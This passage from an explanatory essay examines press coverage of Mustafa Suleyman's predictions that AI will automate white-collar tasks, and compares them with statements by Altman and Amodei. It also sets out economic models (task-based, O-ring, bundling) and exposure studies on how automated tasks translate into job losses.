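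Several outlets went further and reported that he had changed his mind. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* and French site Clubic's *Le patron de l'IA chez Microsoft ne croit plus que l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) both describe him as abandoning an opinion about jobs. Italian site Punto Informatico's *Suleyman di Microsoft ritratta* uses a verb that means "retracts". CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction that AI Will Displace White Collar* (2026) is milder but also attributes to him a prediction about jobs. All four are hard to reconcile with the transcript, in which he expects machines to take over jobs and roles eventually.

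By contrast, Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman clarifies months after warning that AI would* accepts his account in the headline, although the text pokes fun at him for wanting everyone to reread the prediction "with a highlighter". Griffiths (2026) wrote in Business Insider's *AI leaders are shifting how they talk about AI's job impact* that Suleyman was "clarifying a viral remark" and reported that he insisted his view had not changed. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* supports both readings, with "backtracks" in the headline and "apparently misconstrued" in the text.

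Decoder's own title may be the least accurate of the headlines. Suleyman had said that a role does not necessarily disappear when its tasks do. "Won't take your job" drops that qualification and overstates his reassurance in June, much as other headlines had overstated the threat in February.

### His statements before and after

Suleyman had been talking about AI and employment for years. In January 2024, two months before he joined Microsoft, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI tools were "fundamentally labor replacing" over the long term. Fortune (2024) contrasted his enthusiasm for the technology with the doubts of Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who also expected AI to take jobs but not to deliver the promised productivity gains.

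The Davos remark is fairly consistent with Suleyman's November 2025 podcast interview, which The Singju Post transcribed in *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025), and with his 2026 statements.

| Date | Occasion | What AI will do | When | What he said about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Davos | Replace labour | Over the long term | AI is "fundamentally labor replacing" |
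| November 2025 | Silicon Valley Girl podcast | Reach human level on most knowledge tasks | Soon | Structural unemployment by 2050 |
| February 2026 | Financial Times | Fully automate most white-collar tasks | Within 12 to 18 months | No forecast |
| June 2026 | Decoder | Automate sub-tasks, and in time jobs and roles | A few years to 20 years | Roles need not disappear when tasks do |
| December 2026 | Fortune conference | Exceed people on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks | 2027, or 2028 at the latest | No forecast reported |

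He expects machines to master tasks within a few years and to replace labour over a much longer period. This supports his claim in June that he had not changed his mind. It also makes the clarification less comforting than it sounded, because in his view the distinction between tasks and jobs will not protect workers indefinitely. He disagreed with the headlines about how soon jobs would go.

Lichtenberg reports that in December Suleyman expected future models to be "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste", but in June he said people would have more time for judgement once AI had taken the menial work. The two statements are compatible if people have some years of judgement-heavy work before the models become good at that too, but he did not estimate how many. He also said that training runs with 1,000 times today's computing power were already "baked into the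 system", which does not suggest a long wait.

Lichtenberg's article opens with the claim that Suleyman "thinks AI is about to get better than you at your job". Six months after the clarification, Fortune was again turning a forecast about tasks into one about jobs. This claim is easier to defend than the February headlines, because AI can be better than someone at their job without replacing them.

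### Altman and Amodei

Many journalists read Suleyman's June clarification as a retreat partly because two better-known executives had just softened their own predictions. Altman had warned in 2025 that a lot of jobs would disappear. According to Fortune (2026), he said in February 2026 that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but he still expected more real displacement. On 26 May he told a conference in Sydney that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then.

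Altman plainly admitted an error, but only about what had happened so far, and he said of the risk to jobs that "it still may" come about. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, also reports that Altman had let AI answer his emails and workplace messages, but soon went back to writing them himself because people "really do care about our interactions". The experience made him doubt that he would hand over his correspondence "anytime soon", while two weeks later Suleyman put email first on his list of things for AI to automate. CommBank (2026), from the bank that hosted the conference, reports Altman's broader view that people will not be comfortable with AI doing some quite ordinary tasks, even where it is able to. If so, fewer tasks will be fully automated than tests of ability would suggest, though one executive's experience with his email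 is weak evidence for this.

Amodei's position changed less than the coverage implied. His 2025 warning about entry-level office jobs included a rise in unemployment to 10–20%. He was still warning of massive job loss in a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised. On 5 May, at a financial industry event in New York, he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, the remaining 10% would expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it.

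This is close to what Suleyman said a month later, but Amodei gave a reason why the jobs might survive, while Suleyman mostly offered a definition. Amodei immediately qualified his argument, saying that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). This means that new demand might come too late for the people who lose their jobs first.

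Rogelberg wrote that Altman and Amodei were both "admitting they were wrong". The remarks quoted from Amodei contain no such admission, and his next essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, reads more like a restatement of his position. In it he denied being a "prophet of doom" and said that his company, Anthropic, tried to help customers do more with the staff they had. But he also saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", perhaps because of the way AI replicates human thinking in general. He proposed insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), released the same month, states that "we are not seeking job displacement" but also prepares for substantial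 displacement.

Not everyone at the AI companies softened their tone. Boris Cherny, also of Anthropic, told Platformer shortly before June that automation would bring major job losses, along with new jobs. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, was among those who had never been alarmed. According to Rogelberg, he had argued since at least late 2025 that the American economy would create new jobs as it had after earlier disruptions.

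### Why the tone changed

Altman says he changed his mind because the job losses he expected had not arrived. This is partly reasonable, but Rogelberg described the employment data that May as mixed, and it is not obvious what Altman could have learned from the figures between February, when he still expected more displacement, and late May. The explanation does not apply to Suleyman, who denies having changed his mind.

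Public hostility fits the timing better. Angelo reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, was already asking industry leaders in April to tone down their rhetoric. Graduating students booed speakers who praised AI, and Seattle passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in June. In a May poll that Griffiths cites, 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly. The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) linked the decline in warnings directly to worsening public opinion. Lichtenberg considered whether Amodei had sincerely changed his view or wanted to avoid the political damage of talking about a "bloodbath" while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, but did not choose between the two explanations.

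Patel put this explanation to Suleyman. Patel said the whole industry had gone "all in" on replacing jobs, met political resistance and then softened, and wondered whether the resistance had changed how Suleyman was talking. Suleyman answered a slightly different question, saying that his beliefs had not changed in the past six months. He cited a book he had written three years earlier and listed its warnings about surveillance, threats to democracy and the concentration of wealth and power. The list did not include unemployment. He may well have been telling the truth about his beliefs, but he could still have started choosing gentler examples, and he did not deny doing so.

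The third explanation is commercial interest, which is the hardest to test because it can explain almost anything an executive says. Angelo suggested in April that dramatic claims about AI and labour might help justify the high valuations of AI companies. By late May, Rogelberg was linking the softer claims to the coming stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, each valued at an estimated $1 trillion. If commercial interest explains both the alarm and the reassurance, something else must have changed in between, most likely the public mood. An unnamed MIT economist, whom Tech Brew quotes from The Wall Street Journal, thought it "simply bad business" to tell people that your product will destroy the economy.

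Microsoft has been a public company for decades, so the listings cannot explain Suleyman's remarks. But it sells software to employers and their staff, and CXM notes that he spoke within days of the company's developer conference, where Microsoft had presented AI as a tool that works alongside professionals. His superiors and colleagues were also choosing their words carefully. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was saying that the industry needed "social permission". *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also warned that the public would not tolerate a story about eliminating jobs.

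Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went further than either of them in a blog post. He accepted that AI "will displace some jobs", but questioned predictions that it would spread through the economy in a few years, because "the world has never previously seen technology diffusion at that pace", Griffiths reports. Smith did not name Suleyman, but his objection to the predicted speed of adoption applies as much to a forecast that offices will hand over most of their tasks to AI by August 2027 as to one about jobs.

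## What economic theory says about automated tasks and lost jobs

Suleyman said in June that a role need not disappear when machines take over its tasks. Economists have distinguished tasks from jobs for more than 20 years, and most would agree with him on this point. But in their models, automation can either create or destroy jobs in an occupation. Much depends on how many more customers buy if automation lowers prices, and on whether some tasks still need a person.

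### The task-based model

Most economic research on automation uses the task-based model, in which production consists of many tasks, each done by a person or a machine. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set it out in 2003. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), they moved the analysis of automation from occupations to tasks and showed that computers affect routine and non-routine work differently. A routine task, such as recording transactions, follows rules that a programmer can turn into code.

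Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, points out that AI, unlike earlier information technology, can acquire tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but cannot easily write down (Garicano, 2025, in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*). The old list of tasks that computers can't do is therefore a poor guide to what language models can do, but analyzing jobs task by task still works.

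Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used the model in 2018 and 2019 to work out how automation affects demand for labour. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, explains their framework in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Machines take over some tasks, which reduces the need for labour. But production also gets cheaper, so customers may buy more, and producers still need people for the remaining tasks. Innovation also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. For example, an accounting practice might start selling monthly cash forecasts to small shops that could not afford them before.

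New tasks can also pay well. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports research by Autor and others that found workers doing new kinds of work earned more because few people had the expertise. But the new work may go to different people in a different city, some years after the old work has gone.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI takes over tasks that fill 60% of an accountant's hours, so each set of accounts needs 40% of the labour it used to. Suppose also that the AI is free, wages stay fixed and are an accounting practice's only cost, and prices change in proportion to costs. The price of a set of accounts then falls to 40% of its old level.

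What happens to employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If ε is the same at every price, clients buy 0.4^(−ε) times as many sets of accounts as before. Multiplying this by the labour in each set gives employment as a share of its former level:

employment = 0.4 × 0.4^(−ε) = 0.4^(1−ε)

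The AI does the same tasks at each value of ε, but employment differs. At ε = 0.5, clients buy 58% more accounts, which is too few to offset the labour saved, so employment falls to about 63% of its old level. At ε = 1, they buy two and a half times as many as before, and employment stays at 100%. At ε = 1.5, they buy almost four times as many, and employment rises to 158%.

The dividing line is at 1 because clients' total spending stays the same at that value. In this example, all of that spending goes on wages and the hourly wage is fixed, so clients pay for as many hours of work as before.

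The economist Alex Imas and a co-author give a starker example in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm dismisses nine workers.

The price elasticity of demand probably differs between accounting services. A company files its accounts once a year however cheap they become, so demand for that work may hardly respond to price. Demand for advice probably responds more, since many households and small firms presumably go without an accountant or a lawyer because of the cost. A single practice can also face much more elastic demand than the whole profession, because it wins clients from its rivals when it cuts its prices. Practices that automate early could therefore be hiring while the total number of accountants falls.

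### When the assumptions fail

The table shows employment as a share of its former level when one assumption changes and the others hold.

| Change to the example | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 158% |
| AI costs a tenth of the old price | 57% | 80% | 113% |
| Price falls only half as far | 48% | 57% | 68% |
| Price does not fall | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Wages rise by 20% | 58% | 83% | 120% |
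| Wages fall by 20% | 71% | 125% | 221% |

If the practice has to pay for the AI, it can't cut its price as far, and part of what clients pay goes to the software company instead of to accountants. Demand then has to respond more strongly to price to keep everyone employed. If the AI costs a tenth of the old price, the break-even elasticity rises from 1 to about 1.3.

The result depends even more on whether prices fall with costs. A practice with little competition may keep its fees unchanged and take the saving as profit. Clients then have no reason to buy more, and 60% of the work disappears whatever the elasticity. The middle case, where the price falls half as far, also covers a practice that passes on its entire saving but spends half its budget on rent, insurance and software that AI does not make cheaper. Many professional firms probably resemble this practice more than the simple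 example.

Wages can either limit or add to the fall in prices. If demand surges and qualified accountants are scarce, their pay rises and prices fall less. If many accountants are looking for work, their pay may fall, which makes the service cheaper and saves some of the jobs, though at lower pay.

The 60% figure may also be too high in practice. If accountants have to spend a tenth of their old hours checking the AI's output, each set of accounts needs 50% of the former labour rather than 40%. Employment is then 71% of its original level at ε = 0.5, which is higher than it would be without the checking. At ε = 1.5 it is 141%, which is lower than without the checking, because the extra labour also keeps the price up and so limits demand.

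An elasticity that holds for a small discount may also not hold for a price cut of 60%. Clients may double their use of an accountant and then have nothing more to ask. The formula also measures only hours of work in one occupation, not employment across the economy. Employers could shorten the working week instead of dismissing staff, and clients will spend the money they save on something else. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Imas expects more of that money to go to services where customers want a person, such as teaching, care and hospitality. So the number of accountants could collapse without causing mass unemployment, although few 55-year-old accountants will retrain as nurses.

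### Bottleneck tasks and the O-ring model

So far the example has treated tasks as separate, so that removing some doesn't affect the value of the others. In most professional work, though, the value of each task depends on how well the others are done. Accurate accounts, for example, are no use to the client if the tax treatment is wrong.

In 1993, Michael Kremer built a model in which one failed step ruins the whole product, as *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) explains. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has ten linked steps and a worker does each one correctly 95% of the time, the final result is correct only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599).

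Automating part of a job can make the remaining human work more valuable. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and a more careful worker gets one of them right 99% of the time instead of 95%. If people do the other nine steps at 95%, the extra care raises the job's success rate by about 2.5 percentage points. If machines do the other nine perfectly, it raises the rate by four points, so an employer has more reason to pay for someone good at the remaining step. That step is then a bottleneck task, one that still needs a person and so limits how much the whole job can speed up.

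In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among all the tasks in a job. The quality of each task rises with the time spent on it. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can concentrate on the rest, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

Imas works through the version in which a task's quality rises in proportion to the time spent on it. If AI automates six of a job's ten equal tasks, the worker can spend two and a half times as many hours on each of the remaining four. The quality of each rises by the same factor, and multiplying the four increases together gives a factor of 39. The job's total output would then go up as long as AI's work on each of its six tasks was more than about 54% as good as the worker's had been.

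That assumption is generous, because extra time cannot make a correct tax return two and a half times better. If AI instead matches the worker's 95% on six steps and the worker, now less rushed, gets the other four right 99% of the time, the whole job's success rate rises from 60% to 71%, which is worthwhile but not transformative. If the AI is right only 80% of the time on its six steps, the rate drops to 25%, which is too low for any sensible employer to use it.

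The focus mechanism helps to explain Amodei's suggestion in May that the last 10% of a job might expand to fill the day. In the earlier example, the accountant would spend the freed 60% of hours on better work for existing clients. This would protect jobs only if clients were willing to pay for the improvement. If they were satisfied with the old accounts, the practice would again have to choose between taking on more clients and employing fewer accountants.

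Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measuring exposure simply as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up overstates job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. The order of the tasks also matters, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). An accountant can hand six consecutive steps to AI at once, but if those steps alternate with human ones, each handover takes time and can introduce mistakes.

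The same reasoning implies that jobs with few tasks are most at risk. Installing AI in an office is expensive, and Imas argues that employers gain much more from automating the last human task in a job than from automating one of twenty, because only then can they save the whole salary. Imas's main examples of jobs at risk are truck drivers and warehouse workers, while a management consultant has at least seven or eight tasks that depend on each other. Project managers, one of the four occupations Suleyman named, are also at fairly low risk, since AI can approve time sheets and prepare slides while the manager develops ideas and collects the team's feedback.

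A reader commenting on Imas's article noted that this means workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". Pay in a profession could therefore rise even when the profession is close to automation, so accountants could not take rising pay as a sign that their jobs are safe.

### Which tasks go

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the difficulty of the automated tasks matters as well as their number. They compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost many routine tasks to computers. The accounting clerks were left mostly with problem-solving that requires training, and the inventory clerks with counting, stocking and weighing.

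In the model, automating an occupation's easier tasks raises the expertise that the remaining work requires. Fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the hardest tasks lets more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. The figures for the two occupations between 1980 and 2018 are consistent with the model. The number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

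Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations and found the same pattern. They also found that occupations shrank when they lost more tasks than they gained, regardless of how difficult those tasks were. This second finding is hard to reconcile with any claim that an occupation could lose most of its tasks and stay the same size.

In a footnote, Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Their model assumes that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's work is above 1. If it was below 1 for the clerks, their number may have fallen simply because fewer people could meet the demand for bookkeeping with computers, as in the worked example at ε = 0.5.

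What happened to the clerks may not happen with AI, because AI can take over expert tasks as well as routine ones. Suppose it interprets tax law better than most accountants, but a person still has to collect the documents and reassure the client. Many more people could do that job. The number of positions might stay the same or even grow, while qualified accountants lost much of their pay or lost their jobs to people without the qualification. Official statistics might show little change in employment despite these losses.

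### When people and machines can share a job

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as a bundle of two tasks and focuses on the cost of separating them. AI can either help a person with one task or do that task alone while a person does the other. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes one and the job narrows. Demand for labour then falls if the lower price does not lead customers to buy much more. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs more than it saves, so a person still sells the whole service, with AI as an assistant.

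Garicano applied this to Suleyman's prediction in his newsletter, Silicon Continent. He quoted the February sentence and asked whether the jobs would disappear if the prediction came true. He thinks an accountant's job is a strong bundle, because the accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs an audit that banks and regulators rely on and carries the legal risk. He considers the bookkeeping clerk's work, which is recording transactions and reconciling ledgers, a weak bundle.

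He names three things that hold a bundle together:

- Customers' needs are unpredictable. A routine question may turn out to be a delicate one, and switching back and forth between machine and person is expensive. Managers at a customer service company in Hangzhou gave his co-author this reason for keeping human agents after two years of using AI.
- Doing one task improves another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
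- Nobody can separate the contributions. If AI drafts a document, a lawyer signs it and it turns out to be wrong, the client wants to know who is responsible.

These are good reasons to keep a person in the process, but weaker reasons to keep as many people as before. One accountant can sign the audits that ten used to prepare. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a strong bundle can protect a senior job while the junior role that used to do the automated task disappears. In a law firm with one partner and four associates, the partner's bundle of advice, judgement and liability could be impossible to split, and AI could still take over the associates' research. The firm would then have one lawyer instead of five.

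Bundles can also weaken over time. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a July talk, reports that Garicano called unbundling the real threat to workers. He argued that falling coordination costs would let AI take more and more tasks until little of the job was left. Unpredictable work doesn't protect a job by itself either. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, the economics writer Peter Coy repeats Garicano's example of a receptionist who gets a different request from every visitor but may still lose the job to a kiosk because few of the requests are difficult.

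### Coordination and decisions

Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor made a more everyday version of this argument in September. She called Suleyman's forecast "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful" in a column that The Straits Times reprinted as *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026). She found it unclear whether he meant that AI would eliminate the jobs or only that it could, but thought either claim showed little understanding of what other people do all day. She pointed out that office jobs also involve work away from the computer, such as meetings.

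In *اجتماع واحد يومياً يبقي الروبوتات بعيداً* (2026), the Arabic edition of the column, O'Connor draws on a study of Norwegian employees. Meetings took up 12% of their working hours on average and 14% of the wage bill. Most were for planning, solving problems, sharing information and coordinating projects, and firms with higher revenue and pay put more resources into them. She doubts that AI agents can replace this work, because it involves persuasion, argument and knowledge that exists only in employees' heads. She adds that AI may create more of it, because if machines produce far more drafts, designs and code, someone has to decide which to use and fit them together. She also cites a PwC analysis of a billion job advertisements, which found that employers hiring for the most exposed entry-level jobs increasingly wanted management, strategic planning and teamwork skills.

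Her point about the nature of office work is convincing, but the 12% figure is weak support for it. If people were left with only meetings, AI would have taken 88% of the hours, and employment in the worked example would fall to about 35% at ε = 0.5. Some meetings exist because many people have to agree, so a firm with fewer staff needs fewer meetings. The Norwegian correlation could also exist because successful firms have more to discuss. O'Connor's case depends on coordination growing as output grows. In November, she wrote in *هل نريد حقاً أن تقف الآلات وراء ظهورنا في العمل؟* (2026) that the new machine age still involves an enormous number of meetings, even at Anthropic.

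Garicano gives a reason why decisions in particular may stay with people. A building contract might set a March deadline without specifying what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. A project manager decides, and both accept the decision partly because the manager has the authority to make it and will take the blame if it goes wrong. AI may well suggest a better schedule, but no one can sue it or fire it. Garicano thinks AI could in principle gain the same standing once laws and institutions support it. Those took centuries to develop for human managers, so they are unlikely to exist for AI by August 2027.

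### If AI takes the remaining tasks too

All these protections require people to be better than machines, or at least cheaper, at something customers still need. If AI also takes over the bottleneck tasks, the coordination and any new tasks, lower prices bring in more work for machines, and the focus mechanism fails because workers have no remaining tasks to focus on.

The accountant example shows how abrupt this might be. Suppose ε is 1.5, the optimistic case, and AI costs a tenth of the old price however many tasks it does. When each set of accounts still needs 40% of the former human labour, employment is 113% of its old level. When the human share is down to 20%, employment reaches 122%, because falling prices lead clients to buy more. An economist who measured only this stage would correctly report that automation was creating jobs for accountants. As the human share shrinks further,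 employment falls to 86% at a 5% share, 27% at 1%, and zero when no human tasks are left.

In 2024, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled a similar turning point for the whole economy. In their model, AI becomes able to do tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks that only people can do, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and AI reaches it. Wages can also fall before that point if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates work for them.

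The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, considers the extreme case in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He uses "bottleneck" more broadly than above, to mean any work the economy needs in order to keep growing, such as producing energy, advancing science or making decisions. In his model, machines eventually do all of this work, because if people specialised in any of it, their roughly fixed number would hold back the rest of the economy.

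People may still have jobs in Restrepo's model, and he expects their wages to be higher on average than before AGI. But no one can earn more than it would cost to run a computer that does the same work. If an hour of an accountant's output takes $20 of computing, an employer will pay at most $20 for it. As the economy grows and human earnings stay under this ceiling, workers' share of national income approaches zero.

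Some work might stay with people because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Restrepo's possible examples include the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most human work "won't be automated" because it is not important enough. This work stays with people only as long as they do it for less than a machine would cost.

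Several economists doubt the assumptions or the speed of the transition. In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think it much less certain that workers would end up better off, partly because pay has tended to fall when machines take over the most expert tasks. They also expect a slow transition, since AI can remain more expensive than a human worker long after it becomes able to do a task. In some work, such as professional sport, customers pay to watch a human.

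Garicano works out three conditions that must all hold before people become redundant. AI has to work without human involvement, there has to be more computing power than problems worth solving, and it has to be expensive to turn people's vague needs into new problems that AI can tackle. If every piece of work still needs a person at some point, for judgement or legal responsibility, everyone stays employed however cheap the AI is, although pay becomes more equal because deep knowledge is worth less.

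Pedro Serôdio argues in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that an AI better than people at every task would still have limited computing power, so it would make sense to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. He also argues that firms employ staff because nobody can write down in advance everything a job will require, and because trust between employer and worker does not come from intelligence alone.

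Serôdio and Restrepo disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because both can imagine people working beside machines that outperform them. It is harder to say what that work would pay. A job that exists only at a wage below the legal minimum, or below what a person can live on, is lost for practical purposes. Restrepo's argument is little help in predicting the next year, though. He describes where an economy might end up after computing power has become abundant, without saying when, while Suleyman's forecast period ends in August 2027.

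### When "most tasks automated" means "most jobs lost"

Automated tasks can lead to lost jobs in two ways. In the first, AI automates most but not all of the work, and demand grows too little to make up for the labour saved. The table uses the worked example, with free AI and fixed wages, to show how low the elasticity has to be for an occupation to lose more than half its jobs.

| Share of hours automated | If prices fall by the full saving | If prices fall by half the saving |
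|---|---|---|
| 60% | below 0.24 | below 0.63 |
| 75% | below 0.50 | below 1.47 |
| 90% | below 0.70 | below 2.69 |

Automating 60% of the work would count as "most", but it would eliminate most of the jobs only if demand barely responds to price or firms keep much of the saving. At 90%, most of the jobs would go even in an ordinary market where demand is moderately unresponsive to price. The predicted job losses therefore depend heavily on how much more than half Suleyman meant by "most", and on whether he was counting hours.

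Low elasticity leads to job losses only if other conditions also hold. Employers must hand the tasks over to machines and be able to combine the remaining work into fewer jobs, as a law firm can when one partner supervises what four associates used to do. They must not use the time saved to provide better service that clients will pay for. Any new tasks must be too few to replace the lost work, or must go to machines or to people in other occupations. These conditions seem more likely to hold for standard compliance work, where clients want the minimum the law requires, than for legal or business advice.

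In the second way, AI takes over both the bottleneck tasks and the new ones, and can do them for less than the wages people would accept. The elasticity of demand then no longer affects the number of jobs, because AI does any extra work. If AI reaches human level on all professional tasks, a possibility Suleyman's prediction allowed with the words "if not all", the argument that most jobs will survive depends on cost, law and customers' preference for people.

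## Studies that count the tasks AI could do or already does

Whether an occupation keeps its jobs depends partly on how much of its work AI takes over. Economists and AI companies have tried to measure this share, but their estimates differ widely, sometimes within a single paper. Much of the difference comes from what they count.

### From task lists to percentages

Most of these studies start from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks each involves. It lists about 19,000 tasks for roughly 1,000 occupations, and groups the tasks into broader activities that many occupations share, such as editing documents. Researchers either rate whether AI could do each of an occupation's tasks, or look for those tasks in records of what people use AI for. They then add up the results to get the occupation's exposure, which is not a forecast of job loss.

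Counting every task equally can give odd results. When *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) did not weight tasks by importance, barbers appeared fairly highly exposed to language models, presumably because keeping accounts counted as much as cutting hair.

### Whole occupations or individual workers

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. "High risk" meant a probability above 70% that computers could do an occupation's work, perhaps within a decade or two. Experts labelled the occupations they felt sure about, and Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to estimate the rest. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at about 9%. They looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, which vary a lot between people with the same job title.

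Suppose a country has 100 bookkeepers. Thirty only enter and reconcile figures, and the other 70 also meet clients and chase disputed payments. Two researchers can hold the same view of the technology and still count different numbers of high-risk jobs. A researcher who rates the occupation as a whole, and decides that computers could do the typical bookkeeper's work, counts all 100, while one who looks at each bookkeeper's tasks counts 30.

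Suleyman named whole occupations in February, as Frey and Osborne had. His prediction will sound more threatening to someone who imagines that all accountants do the same work than to someone who remembers how much their work varies. But the 9% figure doesn't refute him, because it relies on judgments that experts made about computers before language models existed. It also counts only jobs in which machines could do nearly everything, while he predicted the automation of most tasks.

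### What "exposed" means for language models

Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, produced the estimates that later studies have relied on most. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, without a loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. People familiar with the models rated the tasks, and GPT-4 rated them separately. A task was directly exposed if a chatbot alone could save that much time, and indirectly exposed if someone would first have to build extra software around the model.

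The most quoted results are that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. The 19% figure counts each indirectly exposed task as half a task. Counting only direct exposure lowers it to 3%, and counting indirect exposure in full raises it to 49%. All three figures use the same human ratings and differ only in how much weight they give to indirect exposure, which depends on software that nobody had built yet.

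Accountants and auditors scored 100% when GPT-4 did the rating and indirect exposure counted in full. This score means that software could at least halve the time each task takes. If it exactly halved the time for every task, AI would not have fully automated any of them, and each set of accounts would still need half the labour. As in the earlier worked example, the effect on employment would then depend on how much more work clients bought.

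The ratings are rough. GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while the human raters put 15 in that category. Their labels matched about two thirds of the time when they had to separate direct from indirect exposure. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so few of them are likely to have known what an auditor does all day. Both they and GPT-4 also tended to have trouble rating the tasks that matter most for Suleyman's four occupations, such as meetings, negotiations and decisions that need human oversight by rule or custom.

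The raters also had early 2023 models in mind. Models have improved since, so the study's figures are probably too low for many tasks, at least as a measure of what AI can speed up. Eloundou and colleagues gave no timetable.

### Microsoft's study of Copilot conversations

Records of actual use avoid some of the guesswork. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed about 200,000 anonymised American conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. All five researchers worked for Microsoft. They used a language model to match each conversation to O*NET's work activities, once for what the user wanted to achieve and once for what the chatbot did.

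In 40% of conversations, the user's activities and the chatbot's did not overlap at all. For instance, when an accountant asks why a spreadsheet formula fails, the accountant is analysing financial data but the chatbot is explaining software. A chatbot's popularity doesn't necessarily mean it is doing its users' jobs, because much of the time its work was closer to that of a tutor or a help desk.

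The researchers then gave each occupation an "AI applicability score", counting only activities that make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. For each activity, they multiplied its importance in the occupation by the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the request, and by the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity makes up a tenth of a job, and the chatbot completes the request in 80% of conversations and could handle at least a moderate part of the activity in 50%, the activity adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 to the score.

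A score of 0.20 does not mean that AI does 20% of the job. The level depends heavily on the 0.05% threshold, and Tomlinson and colleagues consider comparisons between occupations more meaningful than the scores themselves. Media and communication workers scored highest of the occupational groups, at 0.38. Surprisingly, baggage porters, bellhops and concierges scored higher (0.30) than lawyers and judges (0.17), perhaps because hotel staff answer a lot of questions.

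### The list of doomed jobs

The press treated the study in July 2025 much as it treated Suleyman's prediction seven months later. The paper ranked occupations by how useful a chatbot might be to them, and several outlets reported the top 40 as jobs that AI would take. Windows Central's *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* (2025) began with "RIP for journalists" and had a photo caption about robots taking jobs in increasing numbers. The same outlet later reported that Suleyman expected white-collar jobs to vanish. The Australian magazine Information Age wrote that the study had left some workers worried that their occupation could be among the first to disappear.

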